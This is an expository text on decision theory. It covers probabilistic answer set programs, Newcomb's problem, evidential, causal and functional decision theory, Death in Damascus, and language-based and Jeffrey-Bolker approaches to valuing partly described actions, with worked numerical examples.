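Poole required the rules to give exactly one world for every setting of the facts and decisions. One way to guarantee this is to make the program *acyclic*, which means that we can number the statements so that each rule derives a statement only from statements with lower numbers. In the weather program, we can give 1 to rain, wind and the two decisions, 2 to the umbrella's breaking and 3 to being dry. We then work out whether each statement is true in that order, without revisiting any.

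Cozman and Mauá describe a program that breaks this condition. A person sleeps if she is not working and doesn't have insomnia, and works if she is not sleeping. She has insomnia with probability 0.3, and in that case she works. If she doesn't have insomnia, the rules allow one world in which she sleeps and another in which she works, and don't determine which occurs.

One way to interpret such a program is to leave the 0.7 undivided and conclude only that the probability of working lies between 0.3 and 1. *Well-founded semantics* instead leaves sleep and work undefined when she doesn't have insomnia. *smProbLog* (2023) divides a setting's probability equally among the worlds that setting allows, so the probability of working is 0.65.

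The interpretation can affect which action is best. *Solving Decision Theory Problems with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (Azzolini, Bellodi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shop that can send advertisements to Anna and Bob at a cost of 2 each. Anna goes shopping with probability 0.8 and Bob with probability 0.5. If Anna shops after getting an advertisement, she buys spaghetti, worth 6 to the shop, or steak, worth 1. Bob buys spaghetti or beans, each worth 7. The shop has only one packet of spaghetti. No rule determines what either of them buys, so the expected utility of an action can be a range.

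| Advertise to | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Anna | −1.2 | 2.8 |
| Bob | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | 0.3 | 4.3 |

Advertising to Bob has the highest guaranteed value, and advertising to both has the highest possible value. If we divide each setting's probability equally among its worlds, advertising to both is best, with an expected utility of about 1.97. But equal division relies on an unstated assumption about the customers. When both shop, three worlds are possible and Anna buys spaghetti in only one, so her chance of buying spaghetti falls from 1/2 to 1/3 just because Bob is in the shop. Using a range makes it harder to choose an action, but keeps it clear that information is missing.

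Some rules allow no world. For example, if a barber is a villager and shaves exactly those villagers who don't shave themselves, then he shaves himself exactly when he doesn't. A setting that leads to such a contradiction has a probability, but there is no world to assign that probability to.

### The cost of listing worlds

A program with n independent yes-or-no facts has 2ⁿ possible settings of those facts. The weather program has two facts and two decisions, so we had to work out four worlds for each of four actions, or 16 in total. With thirty facts, each action would have more than a billion worlds. Azzolini and colleagues say that listing every case is feasible only for trivial problems, and they use it only as a baseline for a faster method.

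We can often group settings instead of listing them all. To find out whether a walker with only an umbrella stays dry, we first ask whether it rains. If it doesn't, she stays dry and we don't need to ask about the wind. Van den Broeck and colleagues store such questions in decision diagrams, which combine cases that lead to the same result.

Some problems remain hard even with grouping. Cozman and Mauá show that exact inference is PP-complete even for acyclic programs without variables. The class PP includes the problem of deciding whether more than half of all settings make a given formula true. A fast method for every such program would also solve every problem in the class NP quickly, and nobody has found one. For large programs, people may therefore have to accept approximate distributions, and an approximation could reverse a choice as close as 43 against 42.

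Letting plans depend on observations adds to the computation. The walker has four actions, so if she can check one yes-or-no fact first, she has 4² = 16 plans. If she can check five, there are 32 possible combinations of observations and 4³² plans, about 18 billion billion. Poole describes finding the best plan as computationally prohibitive even for one person, though he attributes this to the problem itself and not to his way of representing it.

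### Complete only in a chosen vocabulary

The weather program's worlds are complete because each one makes each of the program's six statements true or false: rain, wind, umbrella, raincoat, broken umbrella and dry. They leave out whether the walker is too hot in her raincoat or late for work. If she cares about either, the worlds are not outcomes in the full sense, and the expected utilities may be wrong.

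A smaller vocabulary can give the right distribution in one context and fail in another. Suppose we replace wind with the rule that an umbrella has a 50% chance of breaking when it rains. The umbrella's expected utility is still 43, but the program no longer contains anything we could adjust if the forecast changed to strong wind.

Treating whatever we can't derive as false can also hide mistakes. If the programmer forgot the rule that people are dry when it doesn't rain, the walker would count as wet on every fine day when she took nothing. The expected utility of taking nothing would then be 0 instead of 42. The program would still give every action an exact distribution over complete worlds, so getting one doesn't show that the programmer has fully described the action's effects.

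### Rules as equations

An acyclic program works much like a *structural causal model*, which calculates each variable from its causes and from background variables that the model doesn't explain. As Habib, Belle and He (2026), in *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*, explain, the probabilistic facts correspond to the background variables and the rules to the equations. In the weather program, the equation for "dry" is

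dry = (not rain) or (rain and raincoat) or (rain and umbrella and not broken)

We represent an intervention by deleting any rules for a statement and setting it to true or false. Kiesel and colleagues use this method to answer questions about what would have happened. Suppose the walker took only the umbrella and it broke. We can infer that there was rain and wind. If we keep that weather and change her action, she would have been dry with the raincoat and wet with nothing. We can work this out because the program specifies her acts in Savage's sense, and not only the lottery each act induces.

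In this program, learning that she took the umbrella still gives the same distribution as making her take it, but the two can differ in programs where other variables affect the action.

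## Newcomb's problem and the two distributions of one action

In 1969, the philosopher Robert Nozick published a problem in which learning that one has taken an action gives a very different distribution over outcomes from making oneself take it. He named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it.

A woman faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take only the opaque box, or both. A predictor has already guessed what she will do, and he put the million in the opaque box only if he expected her to take that box alone. Her choice now can't change what the box contains. The predictor is right about 99% of the people who take one box and 99% of those who take both.

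| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that her utility is proportional to money. If she takes one box, the predictor has probably foreseen it, so the chance that the box is full is 99%, and her expected utility is

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

If she takes both, the chance is only 1%, and her expected utility is

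0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

By this calculation, she should take one box. But the box is already full or empty. Let p be her probability that it is full, and suppose we use the same p for both actions. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000p, and taking both is worth

p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

so taking both is better by $1,000, whatever p is.

The two calculations use the same utilities and differ only in P_A(o), the probability of outcome o supposing she chooses A. If she is almost sure that she will take both boxes, p is about 0.01, and taking both is worth about $11,000 on either calculation. The results differ for the option she is going to reject, taking one box, which is worth $990,000 on the first calculation and about $10,000 on the second.

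The predictor doesn't have to be this accurate. If he is right with probability R, the first calculation favours one box whenever R is above 0.5005. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, uses this to answer philosophers who dismiss the problem as science fiction. A predictor with present-day technology could beat a coin toss using statistical patterns, such as those in people's ages and school grades. Neal thinks that once we picture such a predictor, taking both boxes is clearly right.

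### Evidential and causal definitions

*Evidential decision theory*, which Jeffrey endorsed, uses the ordinary conditional probability:

P_A(o) = P(o | A) = P(o and A) / P(A)

It therefore ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had done them.

*Causal decision theory* asks instead what would happen if she did A. In a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed the probability of a counterfactual:

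P_A(o) = P(A □→ o)

where A □→ o means "if she did A, o would result". Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed the idea. They thought it rational for anyone weighing a major decision to ask what would happen if she performed each act.

Lewis and Brian Skyrms averaged over causal hypotheses:

P_A(o) = Σ P(K)·P(o | K and A)

Each K describes how the things she cares about depend on what she does. The two relevant hypotheses here are that the box is full whatever she does and that it is empty whatever she does. The evidential formula weights each hypothesis by P(K | A), which changes with the action, while the causal formula weights it by P(K), which is the same for every action. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* connects the causal formula with Stalnaker's by treating each K as a list of counterfactuals, one for each action.

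A more recent version uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's interventions:

P_A(o) = P(o | do(A))

Suppose the woman's character influences both her choice and the prediction. Her taking one box is then evidence about her character, and so about the prediction. To calculate do(one box), we intervene on her choice as we did in the weather program, so her character, the prediction and the contents of the box stay as they were. All three causal formulas therefore give the box the same probability of being full whichever action she considers.

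The name "causal" is slightly misleading. Suppose two neighbours each throw a bucket of water on a small fire, and either bucket would have been enough. Each neighbour helped put the fire out, but it would have gone out without her. *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023) argues that in cases like this, a person's choice should depend on what would happen if she acted, not on what her action causes.

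Savage's method of adding up the probabilities of states gives the causal answer only if we choose the states well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents the problem with the states "right prediction" and "wrong prediction". Taking one box then pays $1,000,000 if the prediction is right and nothing if it is wrong, while taking both pays $1,000 if it is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong. If we give "right" a probability of 0.99 for both actions, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, which is the evidential answer. Lewis's formula excludes these states because a state is supposed to be something the chooser doesn't control, and once the predictor has filled the box, whether he was right depends on her choice.

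### Good news that changes nothing

The main argument for the evidential definition is that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million, and nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000. The definition is also easier to apply because, as *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out, we can estimate the probabilities by watching similar people face the same choice, without working out what causes what.

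The traditional objection is the smoking lesion, a hypothetical case in which smoking is harmless but a lesion both makes people want to smoke and gives them cancer. Smoking is then evidence of cancer, so the conditional probabilities count against smoking, even though quitting wouldn't prevent cancer.

The philosopher Ellery Eells answered with what others call the *tickle defence*. If the lesion works by making a person want to smoke, she can notice the desire before she decides. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so she may as well smoke. But similar reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem. If she knows the beliefs and desires the prediction was based on, her choice gives her no further evidence about what the box contains, and she should take both boxes. The defence therefore removes the objection by giving up the evidential theory's distinctive answer. It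 also fails if she doesn't know her own motives.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. If the house has no termites and she will pay, or if it has termites and she won't pay, he sends her a letter that demands $1,000 and explains this rule.

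Once she receives the letter, she can be sure she has no termites if she pays and that she has them if she refuses. Evidential theory therefore recommends paying, even though paying doesn't remove termites. If the probability of termites is t, a person who would pay loses $1,000,000t + $1,000(1 − t) on average, and a person who would refuse loses only $1,000,000t. Evidential theorists who defend taking one box because it makes people richer can't defend paying the blackmailer for the same reason.

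### Taking the fixed contents as given

The causal argument for taking both boxes is that it pays $1,000 more in each column of the table. A woman who takes one box and finds a million could have had $1,001,000 by taking both. Critics point out that people who reason this way rarely get the million. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrational choices. They can add that, before the predictor makes his prediction, it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, although acting on it later would still be irrational.

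*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) provides a way to calculate when such a disposition leaves people better off. The model includes a variable for the decision theory a person follows, and Sjölander asks how people would do on average if a policymaker could set that variable for everyone. Let Δ be the amount by which teaching causal instead of evidential decision theory raises the chance that the predictor expects people to take both boxes. People who learn causal decision theory gain the $1,000 but lose an average of $1,000,000Δ, so they do better only if Δ is below 0.001.

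This condition is different from accuracy. A predictor might be right about 99% of today's population by looking only at age and education. Learning a decision theory wouldn't change either of these, so Δ would be zero. If he instead reads signs of how people reason, such as their brain activity, Δ could be close to 1. Because the policymaker acts before the prediction, a causal theorist could agree to teach evidential theory in the second case and still use the causal distribution when she stands in front of the boxes.

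Neal argues that causal theory recommends taking one box when the predictor is nearly perfect. He thinks the predictor could be that accurate only by simulating the woman's thoughts, and that the simulation would be conscious. The woman can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation, and if she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose she gives this a probability of q and wants the original to get the money either way. Taking one box then gains $1,000,000q on average and costs $1,000(1 − q), so it is better whenever q is above about 0.001. This reconciles causal theory with the intuition in favor of taking one box, but only for people who accept that a simulation would be conscious and that only a simulation could be so accurate.

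### Choosing the output of a procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory*, which also uses an intervention but applies it earlier. They think of a person as carrying out a decision procedure, f, that turns her beliefs, aims and observations into an action. The definition is

P_A(o) = P(o | do(f outputs A))

An accurate predictor has in effect worked out what f will output, so this intervention changes both her action and his earlier prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the action and the prediction to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If 6288 + 1048 had a different answer, both calculators would display it, although no signal passes between them. The probability that the box is full is therefore 0.99 if f outputs "one box" and 0.01 if it outputs "both", which again gives expected payoffs of $990,000 and $11,000.

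Under functional theory, unlike evidential theory, the homeowner in the blackmail case should refuse to pay, because whether her house has termites doesn't depend on her procedure. In prediction cases, the right choice under functional theory depends on how the predictor works. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed follower of functional theory would then take both, because the prediction doesn't depend on her reasoning. She should do the same if the predictor looks only at her age and grades.

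The main argument for functional theory is that its followers do well both in Newcomb's problem and against the blackmailer. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that causal theorists already treat predictors and lesions differently. Before the prediction, a causal theorist would commit to taking one box, because this would cause the predictor to fill it, but she would never commit to not smoking, because this would have no effect on the lesion. Functional theory explains the difference without requiring anyone to commit in advance.

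The theory is hardest to accept when both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million only if he expects the woman to leave the $1,000 when she sees a full box. She looks and sees the million. Causal and evidential theory both recommend taking everything, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. Functional theory recommends leaving the $1,000. If she would take both boxes on finding the million missing, the theory values leaving the $1,000 at

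0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

and taking it at

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The second sum gives the million a 99% chance of being missing, although she is looking at it.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend this answer with a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and will rescue her only if she will pay $1,000 when they reach the city. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy, so people who would refuse to pay once they were safe usually die. Many people think she should pay on arrival, and her choice has the same structure as the one with transparent boxes. The comparison is a good argument for being the kind of person who pays, but it is less convincing as an account of what would follow from an action, because the distribution contradicts what the chooser can see. The distribution is a better fit for a plan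 she makes before she looks than for a choice she makes afterwards.

The definition itself also has a problem. If f is a fixed mathematical function, it cannot output anything other than what it does, so do(f outputs A) usually requires supposing something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory compared with causal theory is the lack of a satisfactory theory of such suppositions. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal and published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*, has worried that these suppositions could break the rules of probability, for instance by making a statement and its negation both certain.

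Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, replies that most people can avoid the impossibility. They don't know exactly which procedure they follow, so they can suppose that "whatever procedure I use" outputs something else. This is possible because they might have used another procedure. On this reading, functional decision theory still recommends taking one box. The problem remains for an agent that is certain of its procedure, such as an artificial agent that can read its own code. Kocurek thinks existing theories of impossible suppositions can deal with Schwarz's worry, but that we still need a better account of how to assign probabilities to these suppositions.

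### Probabilities for one's own actions

The evidential formula divides by P(A), so it is undefined when P(A) is zero. Suppose someone can take either $1 or $100, and is certain that she will take the $1. She can't condition on taking the $100, so she has nothing to compare the $1 with and takes it.

Yudkowsky and Soares show that the problem remains even if she is slightly unsure what she will do, as real people always are. Suppose she believes that she would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray disrupted her brain, in which case she would need a $1,000 check-up. Conditional on taking the $100, she expects to lose $900. She therefore takes the $1, and her belief turns out to be correct. Under the causal formulas, which don't divide by P(A), she should take the $100. An evidential theorist can call her belief unreasonable, but her own choices will never give her evidence against it.

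The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi object more generally to a person assigning probabilities to the actions she is choosing between. Levi holds that someone deliberating about what to do cannot also predict what she will do. One difficulty is that we usually measure probabilities by the bets a person would accept, and a bet on her own action can change the action. If someone bets her $5,000 that she will take one box, she has a new reason to take both. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures.

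Joyce replies that she can have such probabilities even if bets can't measure them. In his view, a person who regards herself as free doesn't have to base them only on her past behaviour, because her decision gives her new evidence about what she will do. Evidential theorists could also take conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. The predictor's record would then supply the 99% even if the woman had no probability for taking one box.

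Causal theory can't always do without these probabilities either. If q is her probability of taking one box, her probability that the box is full should be

p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q)

In Newcomb's problem this makes no difference, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every p. In other cases, it can change which action is best.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper found such a case in an old story, and *Death in Damascus* quotes their version. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book, written weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions, and the man will die only if the book names the city he is in tomorrow.

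Levinstein and Soares suppose that the man values his life at $1,000, that fleeing costs $1, and that Death predicts perfectly. Let s be the man's probability that he will stay, which is then also his probability that Death will be in Damascus. If we hold Death's location fixed, as causal theory requires, staying is worth $1,000(1 − s) and fleeing is worth $1,000s − $1.

| His probability of staying | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
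|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $100 | $899 |
| 0.5005 | $499.50 | $499.50 |
| 0.1 | $900 | $99 |

The more he leans towards a city, the more likely he thinks it is that Death will be there, and the better the other city looks. Evidential and functional decision theory don't have this problem, because on both he is certain to die wherever he goes, so he should stay and save the dollar.

Joyce and Frank Arntzenius have each developed a causal answer from Skyrms's work on deliberation. On both accounts, the man shouldn't act on his first calculation, because its result is evidence about what he will do, and so about where Death will be. He should adjust s and calculate again until the two options have the same expected utility. This happens at s = 0.5005, where each option has an expected utility of $499.50, although the man knows that he will die in either city. Joyce thinks he may then go to either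 one. According to Levinstein and Soares, Arntzenius thinks the theory tells him only what to believe at that point, not which action is rational.

Others require a choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it is still the best option supposing one has chosen it. Neither city passes this test, but letting a coin decide does if Death can't predict the coin and the man thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city.

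The philosopher Arif Ahmed showed that this solution fails if the coin costs a dollar. Suppose travel is free and Death can predict everything except how the coin lands. Wherever Death is, the coin gives the man a 50% chance of being in the other city, so its value under causal theory is $499. One of the two cities always has a value of at least $500, so under causal theory he should not buy the coin, even though he is certain to die without it and has an even chance of surviving with it.

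Buying the coin is harder to call irrational than taking one box, so this case may be a stronger objection to causal theory than Newcomb's problem is. Causal theorists could change their theory to recommend the coin, but Rhys Borchert and Jack Spencer argued in 2024 that solutions to unstable cases like the man's are hard to reconcile with taking both boxes.

### Coins that nobody tosses

Stalnaker's formula depends on facts about what would have happened. Suppose someone turns down a bet on a fair coin that would have paid her $10 on heads and cost her $1,000 on tails, and nobody tosses the coin. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, holds that it is false that the coin would have landed heads and also false that it would have landed tails. If she agrees and gives each counterfactual a probability of zero, the probabilities in P(A □→ o) add up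 to zero instead of 1. The formula then gives the bet a value of zero, the same as turning it down, although such bets lose $495 on average.

Stalnaker would call the two counterfactuals indeterminate, so neither is true on his view either. Hájek mainly argues against the moral theory that the right action is the one that would have the best consequences. If a psychopath considers building a doomsday device whose detonation would depend on a coin toss, it isn't true that billions of people would die if he built it. They might die, with a chance of one half, but a theory that considers only what would happen leaves out this risk.

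Averaging over causal hypotheses solves the problem for the bet. Lewis, Skyrms and Jordan Howard Sobel let a hypothesis K specify the chance each outcome would have if the agent took action A, so P(heads | K and A) can be one half even if there is no fact about how the coin would have landed. Sjölander's equations also give the right average, but they assume that hidden factors settle what each action would lead to for each person. Anyone who agrees with Hájek about the coin can use the equations to calculate averages, but should not believe that there are such facts about each person.

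Causal theorists face another difficulty if the world is deterministic. The woman could then have acted differently only if the past had been different or something had broken the laws of nature, so it is unclear what they should hold fixed when they suppose that she acted differently. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment proposes holding fixed whatever her decision doesn't causally affect, including the contents of the box in Newcomb's problem. Hájek thinks that even determinism wouldn't settle what would have happened, because a supposition such as "if you had gone to the pub" doesn't specify exactly when you would have arrived.

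## A minimum wage rise and other actions described only in part

The causal formulas in Newcomb's problem apply to actions whose meaning is clear, such as taking one box, but people often have to judge actions that are described much more vaguely. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, give the example of a policymaker deciding whether to raise the minimum wage to $15. This description specifies the new wage but not whether businesses will close or employers will replace staff with machines. People still form firm preferences about the policy, though they may be imagining different results.

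Savage's theory starts with acts that already specify an outcome in every state, whereas Bjorndahl and Halpern start with the description of the action and derive the rest from the person's preferences.

### The closest world

For example, a vocabulary of three statements (the economy is strong, the minimum wage is $15, and jobs are lost) gives eight complete worlds, one for each combination of true and false. A basic action do(φ) makes φ true, where φ is any combination of the statements using "and", "or" and "not". The action do(true) amounts to doing nothing, because it makes true something that is true anyway. We can build other actions with "if" and "else", such as "if the economy is strong, raise the minimum wage to $15, else do nothing".

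A *selection function* completes the description. For each starting world ω and each φ, it picks one world c(ω, φ) in which φ is true. Stalnaker introduced these functions in 1968 to interpret sentences about what would happen if φ were true, and he thought of the selected world as the closest one to ω. If φ is already true in ω, the closest world is ω itself. The value of an action is then

V(do(φ)) = Σ π(ω)·u(c(ω, φ))

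where π(ω) is the probability of the starting world and u is the utility of the world that results.

Suppose Mia and Tom each advise the policymaker. The minimum wage is now below $15 and no jobs are being lost. Both think the economy is equally likely to be strong or weak. They give a utility of 10 to a $15 minimum wage with no job losses, 6 to leaving things as they are, and 0 to a $15 minimum wage with job losses. For Mia, the closest world with a $15 minimum wage has no job losses, whether the economy is strong or weak. For Tom, it has job losses if the economy is weak but not if it is strong.

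| Action | Value for Mia | Value for Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the wage | 10 | 5 |
| Raise the wage only if the economy is strong | 8 | 8 |
| Do nothing | 6 | 6 |
| Raise the wage without job losses | 10 | 10 |

Raising the wage is Mia's favourite of the first three actions and Tom's least favourite, although the two people have the same utilities for complete worlds and the same probabilities for the economy. Bjorndahl and Halpern propose disagreements of this kind as a subject for future work. A selection function represents how a person fills in the partial description of an action. Tom may fill it in wrongly, and only evidence about labour markets can settle whether he does.

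### Finding the selection function from preferences

Bjorndahl and Halpern prove that if a person's complete ranking of actions satisfies four axioms, we can construct states, probabilities, utilities and a selection function that represent her as maximising expected utility.

The main axiom, *cancellation*, applies to two lists of actions that contain the same instructions in every starting world. For example, "always raise" and "never raise" together give one instruction to raise and one not to raise, whether the economy is strong or weak, and so do "raise only if strong" and "raise only if weak". By cancellation, if Mia likes "always raise" at least as well as "raise only if strong", she must like "raise only if weak" at least as well as "never raise". Cancellation implies transitivity and a form of independence.

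Under another axiom, making φ true only when it is already true is as good as doing nothing. Under a third, if φ covers several more precise alternatives, then in any fully described starting world, doing φ is exactly as good as doing one of them. The last axiom requires closeness to be transitive.

We can use the third axiom to find out what Tom has in mind. We ask him to suppose that the economy is weak, and to compare "raise the wage" with "raise the wage without job losses" and with "raise the wage with job losses". He is indifferent between the plain rise and the rise with job losses, so the world with job losses is closer for him. If he liked both results equally, his answers wouldn't show which world was closer, but which one was closer wouldn't affect his choices either.

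His probabilities are harder to recover. In the proof, a state records how things are and how they were before the action, and utility can depend on both. We can therefore choose any probabilities that give every starting world a nonzero probability and adjust the utilities to match, as we could for the cook who had eaten eggs from the same box.

### Two wordings of one policy

Bjorndahl and Halpern built on *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2021), which first appeared in shorter form in 2006. In that paper, people rank simple programs of the form "if t then a else b", where t is a sentence about the world. The paper derives the states and outcomes from a person's preferences among these programs, so two sentences that describe the same event to an economist may describe different events to that person.

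Blume and colleagues apply this to a 1982 experiment by McNeil and others on treatments for lung cancer. One group read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the operation, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. With radiation therapy, the numbers are 100, 77 and 22. Another group read the same figures as deaths, for example that 10 of 100 die around the time of surgery. In the first group, 18% chose radiation therapy, compared with 44% in the second. Blume and colleagues represent what a person takes for granted as a list of sentences, which they call her theory. If her theory includes "90 of 100 live exactly when 10 of 100 die", and the corresponding sentences for the other figures, the axioms require her to choose the same treatment under both descriptions. If her theory lacks those sentences, she can choose differently without breaking any of the axioms.

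This explanation is so flexible that it predicts little until we know what a person takes for granted. Blume and colleagues cite Grabiszewski's related result that almost any orderly ranking of acts fits expected utility if an analyst may choose new states. But we can check a person's theory separately, for instance by asking her how many of 100 patients die if 90 live.

Blume and colleagues treat basic actions such as "perform surgery" as unanalysed labels. In Bjorndahl and Halpern's framework, the wording of an action also matters. People might react differently to "every citizen is paid at least $15 an hour" and "every business owner pays employees at least $15 an hour", perhaps because the second draws attention to the employers' costs. The axioms allow this only if the person treats the two as separate statements, which she may do if she overlooks that they mean the same thing. Bjorndahl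 and Halpern (2023) acknowledge in *Sequential Language-based Decisions* that she must be indifferent between two statements if each follows from the other by the logic of "and", "or" and "not", as with "A and B" and "B and A".

The 2023 paper also adds plans with several steps, written α; β for "do α, then do β". Each action leads from one complete world to another, so the second step can start in the world where the first ends. Consider the plan "raise the wage; then, if jobs are lost, make it the case that no jobs are lost". Mia expects no job losses, so the second step changes nothing and the plan is worth 10 to her. Tom expects job losses in a weak economy, where the second step would be needed. If the closest world without job losses is then one in which the government reverses the rise, the plan is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 to him. The instruction do(φ) means that somebody makes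 φ true but doesn't specify how, so the details of every step in a plan have to be filled in.

### From one world to a distribution

Tom's colleague Vera thinks that in a weak economy, a higher minimum wage has an even chance of costing jobs. In that economy, she values the rise at 5, a rise without job losses at 10, and a rise with job losses at 0. She is therefore not indifferent between the rise and either of the two more specific versions, which violates the third axiom.

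One remedy is to add a statement that settles the matter, such as "most employers have thin profit margins", and put the even chance there. This is Savage's method of dividing states until each act has one outcome in each. The alternative is to let the selection function return a distribution over worlds:

V(do(φ)) = Σ π(ω) Σ c(ω′ | ω, φ)·u(ω′)

The inner sum runs over the worlds ω′ that might result. Blume and colleagues say they would get similar theorems if each basic choice gave a distribution over outcomes in every state.

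Vera's preferences would then reveal less than Tom's. A value of 5 fits an even chance of 0 or 10, but it also fits the certainty of a few job losses if she gives that a utility of 5. We would also need a rule connecting the distribution for "raise the wage" with the distributions for narrower descriptions. A simple rule gives each world a fixed weight, then removes the worlds in which φ is false and scales up the remaining weights. If the weights are a person's own probabilities P, whatever the starting world, the value of do(φ) becomes

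Σ P(ω′ | φ)·u(ω′)

This is Jeffrey's formula applied to complete worlds. It no longer holds the starting economy fixed, so it gives the evidential value of the rise, which takes into account any evidence the rise provides about the economy.

### Jeffrey and Bolker's ranking of propositions

Jeffrey didn't need the complete worlds. In his theory, a person ranks propositions directly, and the *desirability* of a proposition p is an average over any way of dividing it into incompatible cases p₁, p₂ and so on:

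des(p) = Σ P(pᵢ | p)·des(pᵢ)

The cases are themselves propositions with further cases inside them. Suppose Vera gives these probabilities and desirabilities to three possibilities.

| Proposition | P | des | New P | New des |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise, no job losses | 0.25 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Rise, job losses | 0.25 | −2 | 0.125 | −4 |
| No rise | 0.5 | −1 | 0.375 | −1.33 |
| Rise (the first two rows combined) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.8 |

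On her original numbers, a rise has an even chance of causing job losses, so its desirability is ½ × 4 + ½ × (−2) = 1. She can calculate this without picturing a single closest world or deciding what else would be true in it.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which rankings have this form, and his *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) sets out the theorems for philosophers. The main condition, *averaging*, is that if p and q can't both be true and a person prefers p to q, then "p or q" ranks between them. A second condition, *impartiality*, tests for equal probability. Suppose p and q are equally good and we combine each with the same better proposition r. If "p or r" is as good as "q or r", then p and q must be equally probable, so the two combinations must also be equally good for every other r. Jeffrey admitted that he included this condition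 because the theorem needed it. The theorem also requires that every proposition can be divided further, which rules out complete worlds.

The last two columns of the table show why Bolker's theorem doesn't give unique probabilities. Let m(p) = P(p)·des(p). For incompatible propositions, m adds up just as probability does, so desirability is a ratio of two additive quantities, m/P. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) describe Bolker's result in these terms. Mixing the two quantities, with P′ = c·m + d·P and m′ = a·m + b·P, gives two new additive quantities, and therefore

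P′(p) = P(p)·[c·des(p) + d]

des′(p) = [a·des(p) + b] / [c·des(p) + d]

The new desirability rises with the old one, and so keeps the ranking, if ad − bc is positive and c·des(p) + d is positive for every p. For P′ to be a probability, c·des(p) + d must also equal 1 when p is certain. The table uses a = 1, b = 0, c = ¼ and d = 1. Every combination of the three possibilities has the same rank in both pairs of columns.

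If c is 0, the probabilities stay the same and the desirabilities change only by a positive affine transformation, the same kind of change that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities allow. Any other c loses more information. On the original numbers, the gap between "rise, no job losses" and "no rise" is five times the gap between "no rise" and "rise, job losses", but on the new numbers it is 1.25 times that gap. The chance that a rise leads to job losses falls from 50% to 20%. Even the order of the probabilities changes, since "no rise" was more probable than "rise, no job losses" and is now less probable. Any nonzero c changes the probability order of some propositions, because two probability functions on an infinite domain that put all propositions in the same order must be identical, as Steele and Stefánsson (2015) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory*.

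Vera's probabilities become unique if she also says that the two kinds of rise are equally probable, because c then has to be 0. Preferences alone are enough if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, since any c other than 0 would then make some probabilities negative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley made the probabilities unique in another way in 1998, by adding conditional propositions such as "if the wage rises, jobs will be lost" to the ranking, along with axioms for them.

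### Values without complete worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) uses Jeffrey and Bolker's theory to argue that a rational person's preferences need not come from utilities for complete worlds. He argues against a view he calls reductive utility, which holds that a world is a full physical description of the universe, that preferences come from a utility function on such worlds, and that a computer could calculate that function to any desired accuracy.

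Demski objects to the physical descriptions because people can value things like beauty and consciousness without knowing how to find them in a list of particle positions. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, the proposition "jobs are lost" can have its own desirability, and a person who later learns more can divide it into more specific propositions. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, add that the theory allows a person to have beliefs about her own choices and never requires her to rank things she considers impossible.

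Demski objects to requiring utility functions to be computable, using the example of a button that someone may press on any day. A history is worth 10 if someone ever presses the button and −10 if nobody does. A program that reads the history day by day can return 10 when it finds a press. But if nobody ever presses the button, the program searches forever and never returns −10. So no program can calculate this simple utility function for every history.

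The person herself needs only an expected value that she can update. Suppose she gives probability 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, and so on. Her expected utility starts at 0. After n days without a press it is

−10·(2ⁿ − 1)/(2ⁿ + 1)

which is about −3.3 after one day and −6 after two. Each update is easy, although the utility function on complete histories isn't computable.

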